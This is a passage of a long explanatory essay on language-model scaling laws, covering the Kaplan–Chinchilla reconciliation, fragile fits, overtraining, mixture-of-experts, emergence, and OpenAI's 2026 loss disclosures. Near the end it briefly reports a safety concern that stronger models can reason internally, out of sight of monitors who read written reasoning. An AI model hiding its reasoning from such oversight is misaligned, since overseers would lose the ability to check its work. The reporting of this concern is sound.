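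Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embedding table, which makes almost no difference to the count for a large model but omits most of the parameters in a very small one. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with 1 million other parameters has 4.7 million in its embeddings, and a model with 1 billion others has about 47 million. From the smaller model to the larger, the full count grows about 180-fold but Kaplan's count grows 1,000-fold, which makes the best model size appear to rise too steeply with compute.

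Leaving the embedding table out of the compute count as well adds to the distortion. Enlarging a very small network then appears to take more compute, relative to what it adds, than it really does. The calculation therefore picks models that are too small at low budgets, which makes the best model size appear to grow even faster with compute.

Pearce and Song checked whether this was enough to explain the gap by using the Chinchilla formula to simulate training runs for 20 models in the 2020 size range, then leaving out the embeddings. The best model size grew as *C*^0.74 with the published constants and *C*^0.78 with the corrected ones, close to the 2020 exponent of 0.73. They also trained five real models, all with fewer than 5 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Switching from Kaplan's type of schedule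 to DeepMind's raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, although the DeepMind team had expected it to fall.

Such tiny models are weak evidence about schedules in large runs. But Porian and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2020 study on a much larger scale and, according to Pearce and Song, also found that the uncounted embeddings were the most important cause. The second most important was the warm-up, the first 3,000 steps of Kaplan's runs, in which the adjustments grew to full size. This warm-up was too long for small models and made them look inefficient. The third was incomplete tuning of other training settings.

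### The floor under the curve

The two studies also predict different losses as compute grows without limit. Under Kaplan's law for compute, the loss approaches zero, while under the Chinchilla formula it approaches *E*. *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes*, posted on the forum LessWrong two months after DeepMind's announcement, pointed out that the two laws give similar results over a certain range but behave very differently in the limit.

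In the corrected formula, only the loss above *E* follows a power law in compute, with an exponent of 0.178. Halving that part takes about 50 times the compute. A thousand times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss from 1.97 nats to 1.86. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 and no floor, it would fall to 1.40.

Pearce and Song showed that a law with no floor on the loss looked right in 2020 because a straight line describes a short stretch of a bending curve well. They simulated small models with the Chinchilla formula, left out the embeddings and fitted a law with no floor. They got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069, compared with 0.057 from Kaplan's raw runs.

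The floor, *E*, is the constant that makes the formula fit best, and nobody has measured it directly. Correcting the fit raised the estimate from 1.69 to 1.82 nats. Chinchilla's loss was 0.23 nats above the floor with the published constants and 0.16 above it with the corrected ones. These numbers apply only to DeepMind's text and tokenizer.

### How fragile the fits are

Rounding one exponent was enough to make DeepMind's formula inaccurate. Weng uses a toy simulation to illustrate how tricky scaling laws are to fit in practice, and other researchers have identified several specific problems.

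A problem arises when researchers train every model at the recommended ratio. If *D* is always 20*N*, the size and data terms shrink together, and many different pairs of *A* and *B* fit the results almost equally well. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested how well formulas fitted to runs at a single ratio predict loss at other ratios. The Chinchilla formula accounted for 78% of the variation in loss on average, and Kaplan's for 50%.

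The valleys in the second method are also very shallow. By the corrected formula, a model half or twice the best size for Chinchilla's compute would have a loss only about 0.005 nats higher, so a little measurement noise can move the apparent minimum a long way. The valleys are usually lopsided too, so a symmetrical parabola misplaces the minimum slightly unless the tested sizes are close to it.

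Readers often can't check whether a study has avoided such problems. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many left out details needed to replicate their results. Its experiments confirmed that the results are sensitive to the choices researchers make in fitting.

The Chinchilla formula may also need to change. It treats model size and data as separate sources of loss, whereas Kaplan's joint law let the two interact. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law that combines features of both. On one large collection of runs, this law cut the error in predicting loss by about two-thirds for larger models and by more than half for longer training. On the runs furthest from the fitted range, it did only slightly better than the Chinchilla formula.

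Most of this matters little to a developer choosing a model size, because loss rises only slightly when the size is somewhat off the optimum. It matters much more to a forecaster who extrapolates the curve to a thousand times more compute, because small errors in the exponents and the irreducible loss then have large effects on the forecast.

### Training past the optimum

The Chinchilla rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Developers of popular models may use more compute to run them than to train them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these developers therefore train small models on far more text than the rule recommends. This is often called overtraining, although the model keeps improving throughout.

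The corrected formula gives a rough idea of the trade. Each model in this table would reach Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 nats:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute per token when running (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 140 billion |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 70 billion |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,700 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 35 billion |

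Halving the model's size raises the training compute by 30% but halves the compute needed to process each token after training. The smaller model uses less compute overall once it has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens. Halving the size again is much less worthwhile, because the model needs eight times as much text to make up for its lost parameters. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough. The last row is a rough estimate, since none of the runs used to fit the formula had more than about 500 billion tokens.

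*LLM scaling laws and the $680 billion question* reports that Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter. That ratio is higher than any in this table. A developer who makes this choice accepts a higher loss than the same training compute could have reached. The losses of released models can therefore understate what pre-training could achieve with the compute used to train them.

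### Models that use only some of their parameters

The Chinchilla experiments used dense models, which apply all their parameters to every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. The model therefore has many more parameters than it uses for any one token. By 2022 Google had built models of this type with over a trillion parameters.

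In a mixture-of-experts model, *N* can mean either the active parameters or the total. Training compute depends on the active parameters, but the loss also depends on the total. If a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, is trained on 10 trillion tokens, it gets 200 tokens per active parameter but only 10 per parameter overall. Under the Chinchilla rule, it could therefore count as either overtrained or undertrained, depending on which *N* is used.

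A scaling law for mixture-of-experts models needs at least one more variable, such as the number of experts. In an early attempt to fit one, Clark and colleagues (2022) found that adding experts helped less as models grew. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the study understated the benefit because it trained every model on the same number of tokens, as the 2020 work had. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a survey of more than 50 studies, reports that mixture-of-experts models often don't follow the usual scaling patterns. Developers can still fit a law to a family of models that all activate the same fraction of their parameters, but they can't assume that the constants from dense models apply.

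### Why loss might follow a power law

Whether the curve has to continue depends partly on why it exists. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and none is settled.

Jared Kaplan, Utkarsh Sharma and others have developed a geometric explanation. Text can vary in countless ways, but the variation that matters for prediction may have only *d* dimensions, just as a globe's surface has two dimensions although the globe sits in three. A model with *N* parameters can divide this *d*-dimensional space into roughly *N* patches, whose width shrinks as *N*^(−1/*d*). If the model approximates the right answer in each patch with a linear function, its error shrinks as the square of the width. Loss shrinks as the square of the error, so it falls as *N*^(−4/*d*).

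The corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 would then mean that text has 11 or 12 dimensions that matter, while Kaplan's exponent of 0.076, fitted without an irreducible-loss term, would mean about 53. This wide range makes the theory hard to test on language. If the theory is right, the curve should continue towards the irreducible loss for as long as finer patches reveal more structure.

Michaud and colleagues assume instead that prediction consists of many separate skills, and that models learn the most frequently useful ones first. If the *k*th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(1+α), then after a model has learned the first *n* skills, the combined frequency of those it lacks is proportional to *n*^(−α). If the number of skills a model can learn is proportional to its size, its loss follows a power law in size, even though it may acquire each skill suddenly.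 On this account, the curve continues only while there are rarer skills left to learn and their frequencies follow the same pattern, and neither condition is guaranteed.

Liu's theory of overlapping features, or superposition, also predicts an exponent. Interference between features adds a term to the loss that is inversely proportional to the network's width. If depth increases in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, so this term falls as *N*^(−1/3). The predicted exponent of 1/3 is close to the fitted values of 0.34 and 0.348, and deriving it doesn't require choosing a number of dimensions or a frequency pattern. The law should hold while features greatly outnumber dimensions, but it could break down in a network wide enough to represent every feature without overlap.

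Interference explains the effect of model size but not of data. The blog post *scaling laws* describes work by Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), who predict the data exponent from measurable statistics of the text. If their approach holds up, better algorithms could lower the data curve without making it steeper, which is what Hestness and colleagues saw in 2017.

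## Whether lower loss brings broader ability

Chinchilla's loss was only about 1% lower than Gopher's, but its exam score was almost eight points higher. If lower loss reliably brings gains like that, step 2 of the argument from scaling holds, and researchers can forecast ability by forecasting loss. There is a theoretical case for this, and researchers now have a good deal of evidence about when it happens.

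### The compression argument

The theoretical case starts from the fact that a better predictor of text is also a better compressor. Pre-training therefore searches for a short encoding of text, and the shortest encodings use whatever rules produced the text.

Multiplication shows why predicting text well might require real skill. A list of all the products of two three-digit numbers takes about 2 megabytes, and a large model could store it. For ten-digit numbers, the list would have about 8 × 10^19 entries, far too many for any model to store, while a program for long multiplication takes a few hundred bytes. A model that predicts such products well, including ones missing from its training text, must have learned something like the rule. Supporters of the argument extend this to everything people write about, from proofs to records of chess games.

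One objection is that zip programs also compress text, and nobody thinks they understand it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, replies that even ordinary file compression depends on some sensitivity to structure. It concedes that compression alone doesn't settle what a system understands, and looks instead at the predictive power the system gains. A zip program gains very little, since it mostly exploits repeated strings of characters.

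That reply seems right, but the argument covers only the skills that a nearly perfect predictor would need. Compression comes in degrees, and we can't tell from the argument which of those skills a model has at a loss of 2 nats, or how far the loss must fall before the model gains the rest.

### How a small fall in loss can hide a new skill

Even a skill that a model uses fairly often may barely affect its average loss. Suppose that one token in a thousand is a step in a chain of reasoning, with a loss of 3 nats, and that all other tokens have a loss of 2. If the model learns to reason and its loss on the reasoning steps drops to 0.1, it gives the right step a probability of 90% instead of 5%, but its average loss falls only from 2.001 to 1.998 nats. This drop is about a tenth of the gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

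Another model could lower its loss by the same amount without learning any reasoning, by getting 0.15% better at predicting everything else, including commas. So two models with the same loss could, in principle, have quite different abilities.

### Models with equal loss

In practice, models with the same loss usually have similar abilities, provided that they trained on the same text. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) compared six sizes of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They compared the models at many points during training on the same 300 billion tokens, and tested them on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench with two worked examples in each prompt. When a small model and a large one had reached the same perplexity, their average accuracy was about the same.

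The models also learned things in much the same order. The tokens they finished learning early were mostly prepositions, articles and punctuation. Xia and colleagues generated text to which the smallest model assigned a higher probability than a 30-billion-parameter model did. This text was grammatical but made little sense, with openings such as "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great". Every model at first got better at predicting such text. The larger ones later assigned it lower probabilities, while the smallest did not get past this stage. This fits the compression argument, since the models learned grammar first and learned what is plausible only at a lower loss.

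Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, got a similar result with more than 30 models of their own, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters. They used 12 tests in English and Chinese, covering general knowledge, reading, common sense, exams and mathematics. On each test, the scores of models of different sizes fell along one curve when plotted against loss, whether a model had reached its loss through more parameters or more text.

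Both teams held the training text fixed, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, treat that condition as essential. They rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal loss have equal abilities, even if they differ in size, design, training settings or tokenizer, as long as the training data is the same. They also checked this on two transformer designs with up to 134 million parameters, and scores on several easy tests followed a common trend. The finding does not hold when the training data differs. In the reasoning example, two models trained on the same text see reasoning steps equally often, so they probably learn them at about the same loss. Doubling the share of mathematics in the training text changes how often a model sees those steps, and so probably the loss at which it learns them.

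### Loss and test scores across developers

Loss predicts the benchmark scores of released models surprisingly well, given that the models differ in their training data. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public base models from many organisations on 12 benchmarks. They measured loss per character instead of per token, on recent text that the models were unlikely to have trained on: web pages for knowledge and common sense, Python code for coding, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning.

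The correlation between average loss and average score was −0.93, and a straight line predicted the average score to within about 3 percentage points. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.95. The models varied widely, which makes the pattern stronger evidence than it would be among similar models from one developer.

The correlation was much weaker when the researchers predicted mathematics scores from loss on web pages, or knowledge scores from loss on code. They left three models out of the mathematics comparison because these had probably been trained on the test questions. They also studied only well-trained models, and warned that the result might not hold for models in which the abilities had yet to appear. Over a wider range, the relationship can't be a straight line, because scores can't fall much below chance or rise above 100%.

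Gadre and colleagues (2024) used the link between loss and scores to predict a model's average error over many tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give the formula in the form

score = *a* × *e*^(*cL*) + *b*,

where *L* is the loss and researchers fit *a*, *b* and *c* to smaller models. If *c* is −1, then *e*^(−*L*) is one divided by the perplexity, which is a kind of average probability that the model gives to the correct token. The formula then means that the score rises in proportion to that probability, starting from a base level *b*.

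### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, using a power law with an irreducible-loss term fitted to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was very accurate.

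It also predicted how well GPT-4 would write code, using HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. For each problem, the pass rate is the fraction of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI found that

−average of log(pass rate) ≈ α / *C*^*k*,

and fitted the constants to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The quantity on the left behaves much like a loss, since it is the average surprise at seeing a correct solution. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It recorded its predictions before training finished. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the rest, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

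This is strong evidence that developers can forecast some abilities across a thousandfold increase in compute. But OpenAI chose a favourable case. Its method requires every small model to solve each problem at least once, given enough attempts, so that there is a pass rate to measure. It therefore predicts how much a model will improve at something smaller models can already do occasionally.

OpenAI acknowledged that other abilities were hard to predict. One task, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at it as they grew, so extending the curve would have predicted a worse score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

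### Sudden jumps

In 2022 many researchers thought that such surprises were common. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger models had, and called them emergent. In a typical case, the score stays near chance while compute grows by several orders of magnitude, then rises steeply. These are some of their examples:

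| Ability | First model to show it | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Answering MMLU exam questions | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering truthfully on a test designed to mislead GPT-3 | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

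GPT-3 did no better than chance on the last of these tests when given one worked example. Its developers thought the cause might be its design or its training objective, and suggested a model that could use the text on both sides of a word. Google's PaLM, which kept GPT-3's basic design, then passed the test with about eight times the compute. So flat scores as models grow are poor evidence that further scaling won't help, but nobody could have predicted from GPT-3's scores that it would help, or when.

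These thresholds depend partly on the training data. Du and colleagues note that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute because it trained on more tokens and better-filtered text. This is one reason to plot abilities against loss instead of size or compute.

### A task with ten steps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose that a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it completes the task with probability *p*^10. Suppose also that the model's loss on each step halves whenever compute grows tenfold:

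| Compute | Loss per step (nats) | Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 78% |

Accuracy per step rises smoothly, by less each time. Success on the whole task is close to zero for the two smallest models, then climbs to 61% over the next three rows. On a test with 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and a researcher might conclude that it completely lacked the ability.

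Schaeffer's team found this pattern in real models. When they marked GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers as right or wrong, scores on longer problems jumped suddenly as the models grew. When they instead counted the wrong digits in the same answers, scores improved steadily. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. The team also found that over 92% of claims of emergence on BIG-bench involved just two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exactly correct answer, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. By choosing similar all-or-nothing scores, the team made abilities seem to emerge in small image models.

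Large gaps between the tested models can also make steady improvement look sudden. Xia and colleagues looked at BIG-bench tasks on which the finished OPT models seemed to improve suddenly with size. When they tested the many versions saved during training, they found that performance improved steadily.

This explanation makes the jumps less mysterious, but they still matter. Someone who needs all ten steps done correctly will see the models go from useless to useful over a fairly narrow range of compute. A researcher who had tracked the accuracy per step could have predicted this, but only roughly, because errors in real tasks are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and a model that can check its own work may recover from a mistake. Schaeffer and colleagues also stress that they had not ruled out real emergent abilities.

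### Jumps that remain under other scores

Some jumps remain when the scoring method changes. Du and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar Chinese exam, stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then started to climb. When they rescored both tests by the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which can rise gradually, the bend in the curve remained. Scores on grade-school mathematics problems in English and Chinese also began to rise at a loss of about 2.2, but the team didn't rescore those.

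The multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation, because the same models improved smoothly on RACE, a reading test with a similar format. Du and colleagues suspect the results differ because the exams are harder, since they require broad knowledge while RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer. Their evidence for a real threshold comes from one family of models, and the value of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer.

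Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probability that models give to the wrong options, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). For example, a larger model might raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.10 to 0.20 but raise that of a wrong answer from 0.05 to 0.25. It would then pick the wrong answer despite having become better at predicting the correct one. Xia and colleagues saw something similar in the OPT models, where correct and incorrect options both became more probable as the models improved, and accuracy rose only once their probabilities diverged.

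### How often laws for single tasks fail

Lourie, Hu and Cho checked the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used and found that only 18 (39%) followed a predictable curve against loss. On the other 28, the score got worse as loss improved, rose and fell, jumped, fluctuated too much to predict, or showed no trend. The tests were well known and the collections of text were standard, so unusual materials can't explain the failures.

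Small changes in method also changed the results. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, models trained on two collections of web text followed the same curve when researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, but one collection appeared much better when they measured it on computer code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from web pages to code reversed which collection looked better. CommonsenseQA, another common-sense test, showed a clean trend in one laboratory's experiments and an irregular one in another's, partly because the two used different numbers of answer choices.

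These findings can be reconciled with the strong correlations that Huang and colleagues found. Huang's team matched the text to the ability and averaged over several tests, and the relationship weakened when the text didn't match. In both studies, loss on code is a poor guide to common sense. Lourie and colleagues describe the 39% figure as a result of current practice, which better methods might improve.

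Several groups have since tried to improve these forecasts by replacing average loss as the main predictor. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast a model's score on a task from its losses on individual tokens and its scores so far. Across 66 tasks, this did 44% better than the usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve to average loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses measures designed for each task, tracked over the first 80,000 training steps, to predict the score at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much compute. It also describes a two-stage method that uses test runs taking about 1% of the final model's compute to forecast the loss on a task's correct answers, then converts that loss into accuracy.

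These methods make forecasts for single tasks much more practical, but most of them need early signs of progress on the task. For example, one recent law that predicts accuracy directly from compute works only once a model scores above chance. Forecasts for base models can also miss the effects of post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can shift scores substantially without any change in pre-training compute.

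### Why averages are easier to forecast

A model's average score over many tasks can rise smoothly even if it learns each one suddenly. Suppose a model learns 100 tasks this way, each at a different loss, with the losses spread evenly between 2.2 and 1.8 nats. Each fall of 0.01 nats then adds two or three tasks and raises the average score by about 2.5 points. A forecaster could extend that trend without knowing which tasks the model will learn next. In the theory of Michaud and colleagues, smooth loss curves arise the same way, because models learn many separate skills one at a time.

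Step 2 therefore holds as a general tendency. For models trained on similar data, a developer can forecast the loss of a larger run and from it estimate the average score on a broad set of familiar tests. Even the loss forecast becomes uncertain if it extends too far beyond the smaller runs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues repeatedly fitted the same law to separate samples of 128 small runs, and the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely.

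Forecasting the loss at which a particular ability will appear is much harder. An average score helps little because it covers only the tests that researchers chose to include. General intelligence must extend to work that nobody has turned into a test. Even where a test exists, if every current model scores at chance, the scores show no trend to extrapolate.

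## Larger training runs since GPT-4 and their measured loss

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. For almost two years, no company released a model that had clearly taken much more pre-training compute, and OpenAI's competitors were mostly catching up. Larger runs followed, and in late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic published the losses of their base models. These figures are less direct evidence about scaling than the experiments of 2020 and 2022, because neither company said how much compute each model took.

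### How much compute the largest runs took

OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of GPT-4 or its successors. Outside analysts estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 60 times as much as GPT-3, and that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, probably took about ten times as much as GPT-4, or 2 × 10^26 FLOP. They think OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5, released that August, than for GPT-4.5. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* says that GPT-5 probably did not have a substantially better base model than earlier models, and that pre-training seemed to be giving weaker returns than before.

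Suppose a company trains a mixture-of-experts model on 50 trillion tokens, and the model uses 80 billion of its parameters on each token. Training takes 6 × (8 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4. On 16,000 chips that each sustain 500 trillion operations a second, the run takes about 35 days. A run of GPT-4.5's estimated size would take more than nine months on the same chips.

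Not all later models have needed as much compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute used to train the company's Claude models. Most of those released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and often far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. These models are much more capable than GPT-4.5 and, if the estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, took less than half its compute.

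### The slowdown reports of late 2024

In November 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that there was no wall.

A month later Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told the NeurIPS conference that pre-training as people knew it would end. He argued that computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet to train on. In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that larger pre-training runs lead to more advanced models, just as growing evidence suggested that this approach "may be hitting a wall".

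Claims of a wall could mean several things. The new models' loss might have been higher than the scaling laws predicted, which would count against step 1 of the argument. Or the loss might have fallen as predicted without bringing the abilities developers hoped for, which would be a problem for step 2. Sutskever's point about the internet concerns step 3, the supply of inputs, and could be correct even if the scaling laws held and the expected abilities appeared. The press reports mostly described disappointing abilities and gave no loss figures to show whether the scaling laws had failed.

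Released base models improved slowly during 2024 partly because developers had not scaled them up much, which also explains some of the pessimism about scaling. Developers had released hardly any models with much more pre-training compute than GPT-4, and they had used many of their efficiency improvements to make models cheaper to run.

### What happened to GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, the first public test of a much larger training run. It was better than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had been selling since May 2024. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, GPT-4o scores 127 and GPT-4.5 scores 137, according to 凤凰网.

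But OpenAI had already released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. o1 scores 142.5, and o3, released in April 2025, scores 149. Customers could get better help with mathematics or programming from these reasoning models than from the largest base model OpenAI had sold.

GPT-4.5 was also very expensive to run. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for input text as it did for GPT-4o, and 15 times as much for output text. In April 2025 it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API in July, saying that the new GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many tasks at a much lower price.

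The disappointment with GPT-4.5 was largely about value for money. A ten-point gain from pre-training alone would have looked respectable in 2023, but by early 2025 reinforcement learning had produced a larger gain on a cheaper base model, and GPT-4.5's size made every answer more expensive to generate.

### The return to larger base models

OpenAI's next big advance in pre-training came about a year later, around March 2026, with a model code-named Spud. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) quotes him and adds that OpenAI was widely said to have failed to scale up pre-training over the previous two years.

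Microsoft, which had long relied on OpenAI's models, was also investing in pre-training. It was developing its own base models, including MAI-Base-2, and Microsoft AI (2026) published a long article in October on its frontier pre-training. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on the security of its models' parameters.

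Scores on the public version of the capability index rose clearly over the same period. Epoch AI scores GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) at 150 and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) at 161, and their uncertainty ranges don't overlap. But these scores are for finished models, so they combine the effects of pre-training with those of everything that came after it.

### OpenAI's record of its own losses

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. OpenAI measured them all on the same test set, taken from internal code that it kept out of training. He wrote that OpenAI had hesitated to publish them because competitors would see where it stood, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern.

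The table gives some of the values. The losses for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are approximate and come from Aubard (2026), *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*. The other losses, and the scores on Anthropic's index, come from 凤凰网. The third column converts each loss *L* to the typical probability of the correct next token, *e*^(−*L*).

| Model | Loss (nats per token) | Typical probability of the correct token | Anthropic's capability index |
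|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% | 176.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% | – |

All these losses are far below Chinchilla's 1.97 nats, mainly because code is more predictable than prose. Every opening bracket needs a closing one, and variable names recur.

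The loss hardly moved in the roughly two years from GPT-4 to o3, except in GPT-4.5. thezvi points out that it stayed flat until GPT-5.2, at the end of 2025, and began to fall with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so OpenAI took more than a year to reach that loss again in a model it could afford to keep selling. Most of the fall from about 0.90 to 0.76 came in the seven months between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

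Models' abilities kept improving while the loss stayed nearly flat. On Anthropic's index, OpenAI's models rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss fell by 0.002. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the public index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

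Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But o3 has a higher loss than GPT-4.5 and still scores higher. Kaplan concludes from cases like o3 that a model's loss tends to set a lower bound on its abilities but no upper bound, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

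This is consistent with the earlier finding that models with equal loss have similar abilities, because that finding came from base models and the scores here come from post-trained models. Testing whether a better base model is itself more capable would require comparing the base models of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra after the same post-training, or none. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

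### Which abilities OpenAI links to which losses

Pachocki also tried to connect points on the curve with abilities. His reference points are GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, and GPT-4, at about 0.91. Recent models are below 0.8. According to Aubard, he associates a value of around 0.76 with results in mathematics but does not name the model. He presents 0.68 to 0.70 as an extrapolation and does not know which abilities might appear there.

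A loss of 0.693 nats, the natural logarithm of 2, corresponds to a typical probability of one half for the correct token. At that loss, the model would need an average of one bit per token to encode OpenAI's test code. A model's abilities need not change in any special way at that point, and with another tokenizer, models would reach it at a different level of ability.

OpenAI tied loss to ability more closely when it found that, as their loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out a chain of reasoning, as 凤凰网 reports from Kaplan's article. Long reasoning at inference can't explain the improvement, because a model that answers at once has to do all the work inside the network. Differences in post-training could still explain some of it. OpenAI and Anthropic treat the result as a safety concern, since people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning would miss anything it works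 out without writing down.

All the links between losses and abilities were identified only after the models were trained. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI could predict roughly what loss GPT-4 would reach and its pass rate on short programming problems. But it could not tell that 0.76 was a good loss for mathematics until it had a model with that loss. Smaller experiments had shown the same gap in step 2.

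### The break in early 2026

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, published an analysis for METR. They plotted the losses of the released models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. The best-fitting break was in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year before the break and about 0.156 nats a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. They left the internal model out of the fit.

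The factor of seven is rough. 凤凰网 gives METR's range as about 4 to 10. The fit covers only 13 models, and this kind of fit always places a break somewhere, even when the data bend gradually.

The first line also averages over two different periods. OpenAI lowered the loss by about 0.08 nats between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and then by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3. The pace in 2026 was about 40 times as fast as in the second period, when the loss fell by roughly 0.004 nats a year, but no more than twice as fast as in the first, which lasted about a year at most. A reader who starts the comparison in 2022 could describe 2026 as a return to rapid progress after a long stall.

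Release dates also complicate the fit, because a company may release a finished model within weeks or hold it for months. If OpenAI shortened that delay in 2026, the later points would be closer together and the fitted line steeper, even if models finished training at a constant rate. The internal model was already at 0.732 in the month OpenAI released a model at 0.761, which shows how much the choice of date matters. It would be better to fit the line to the dates when pre-training finished.

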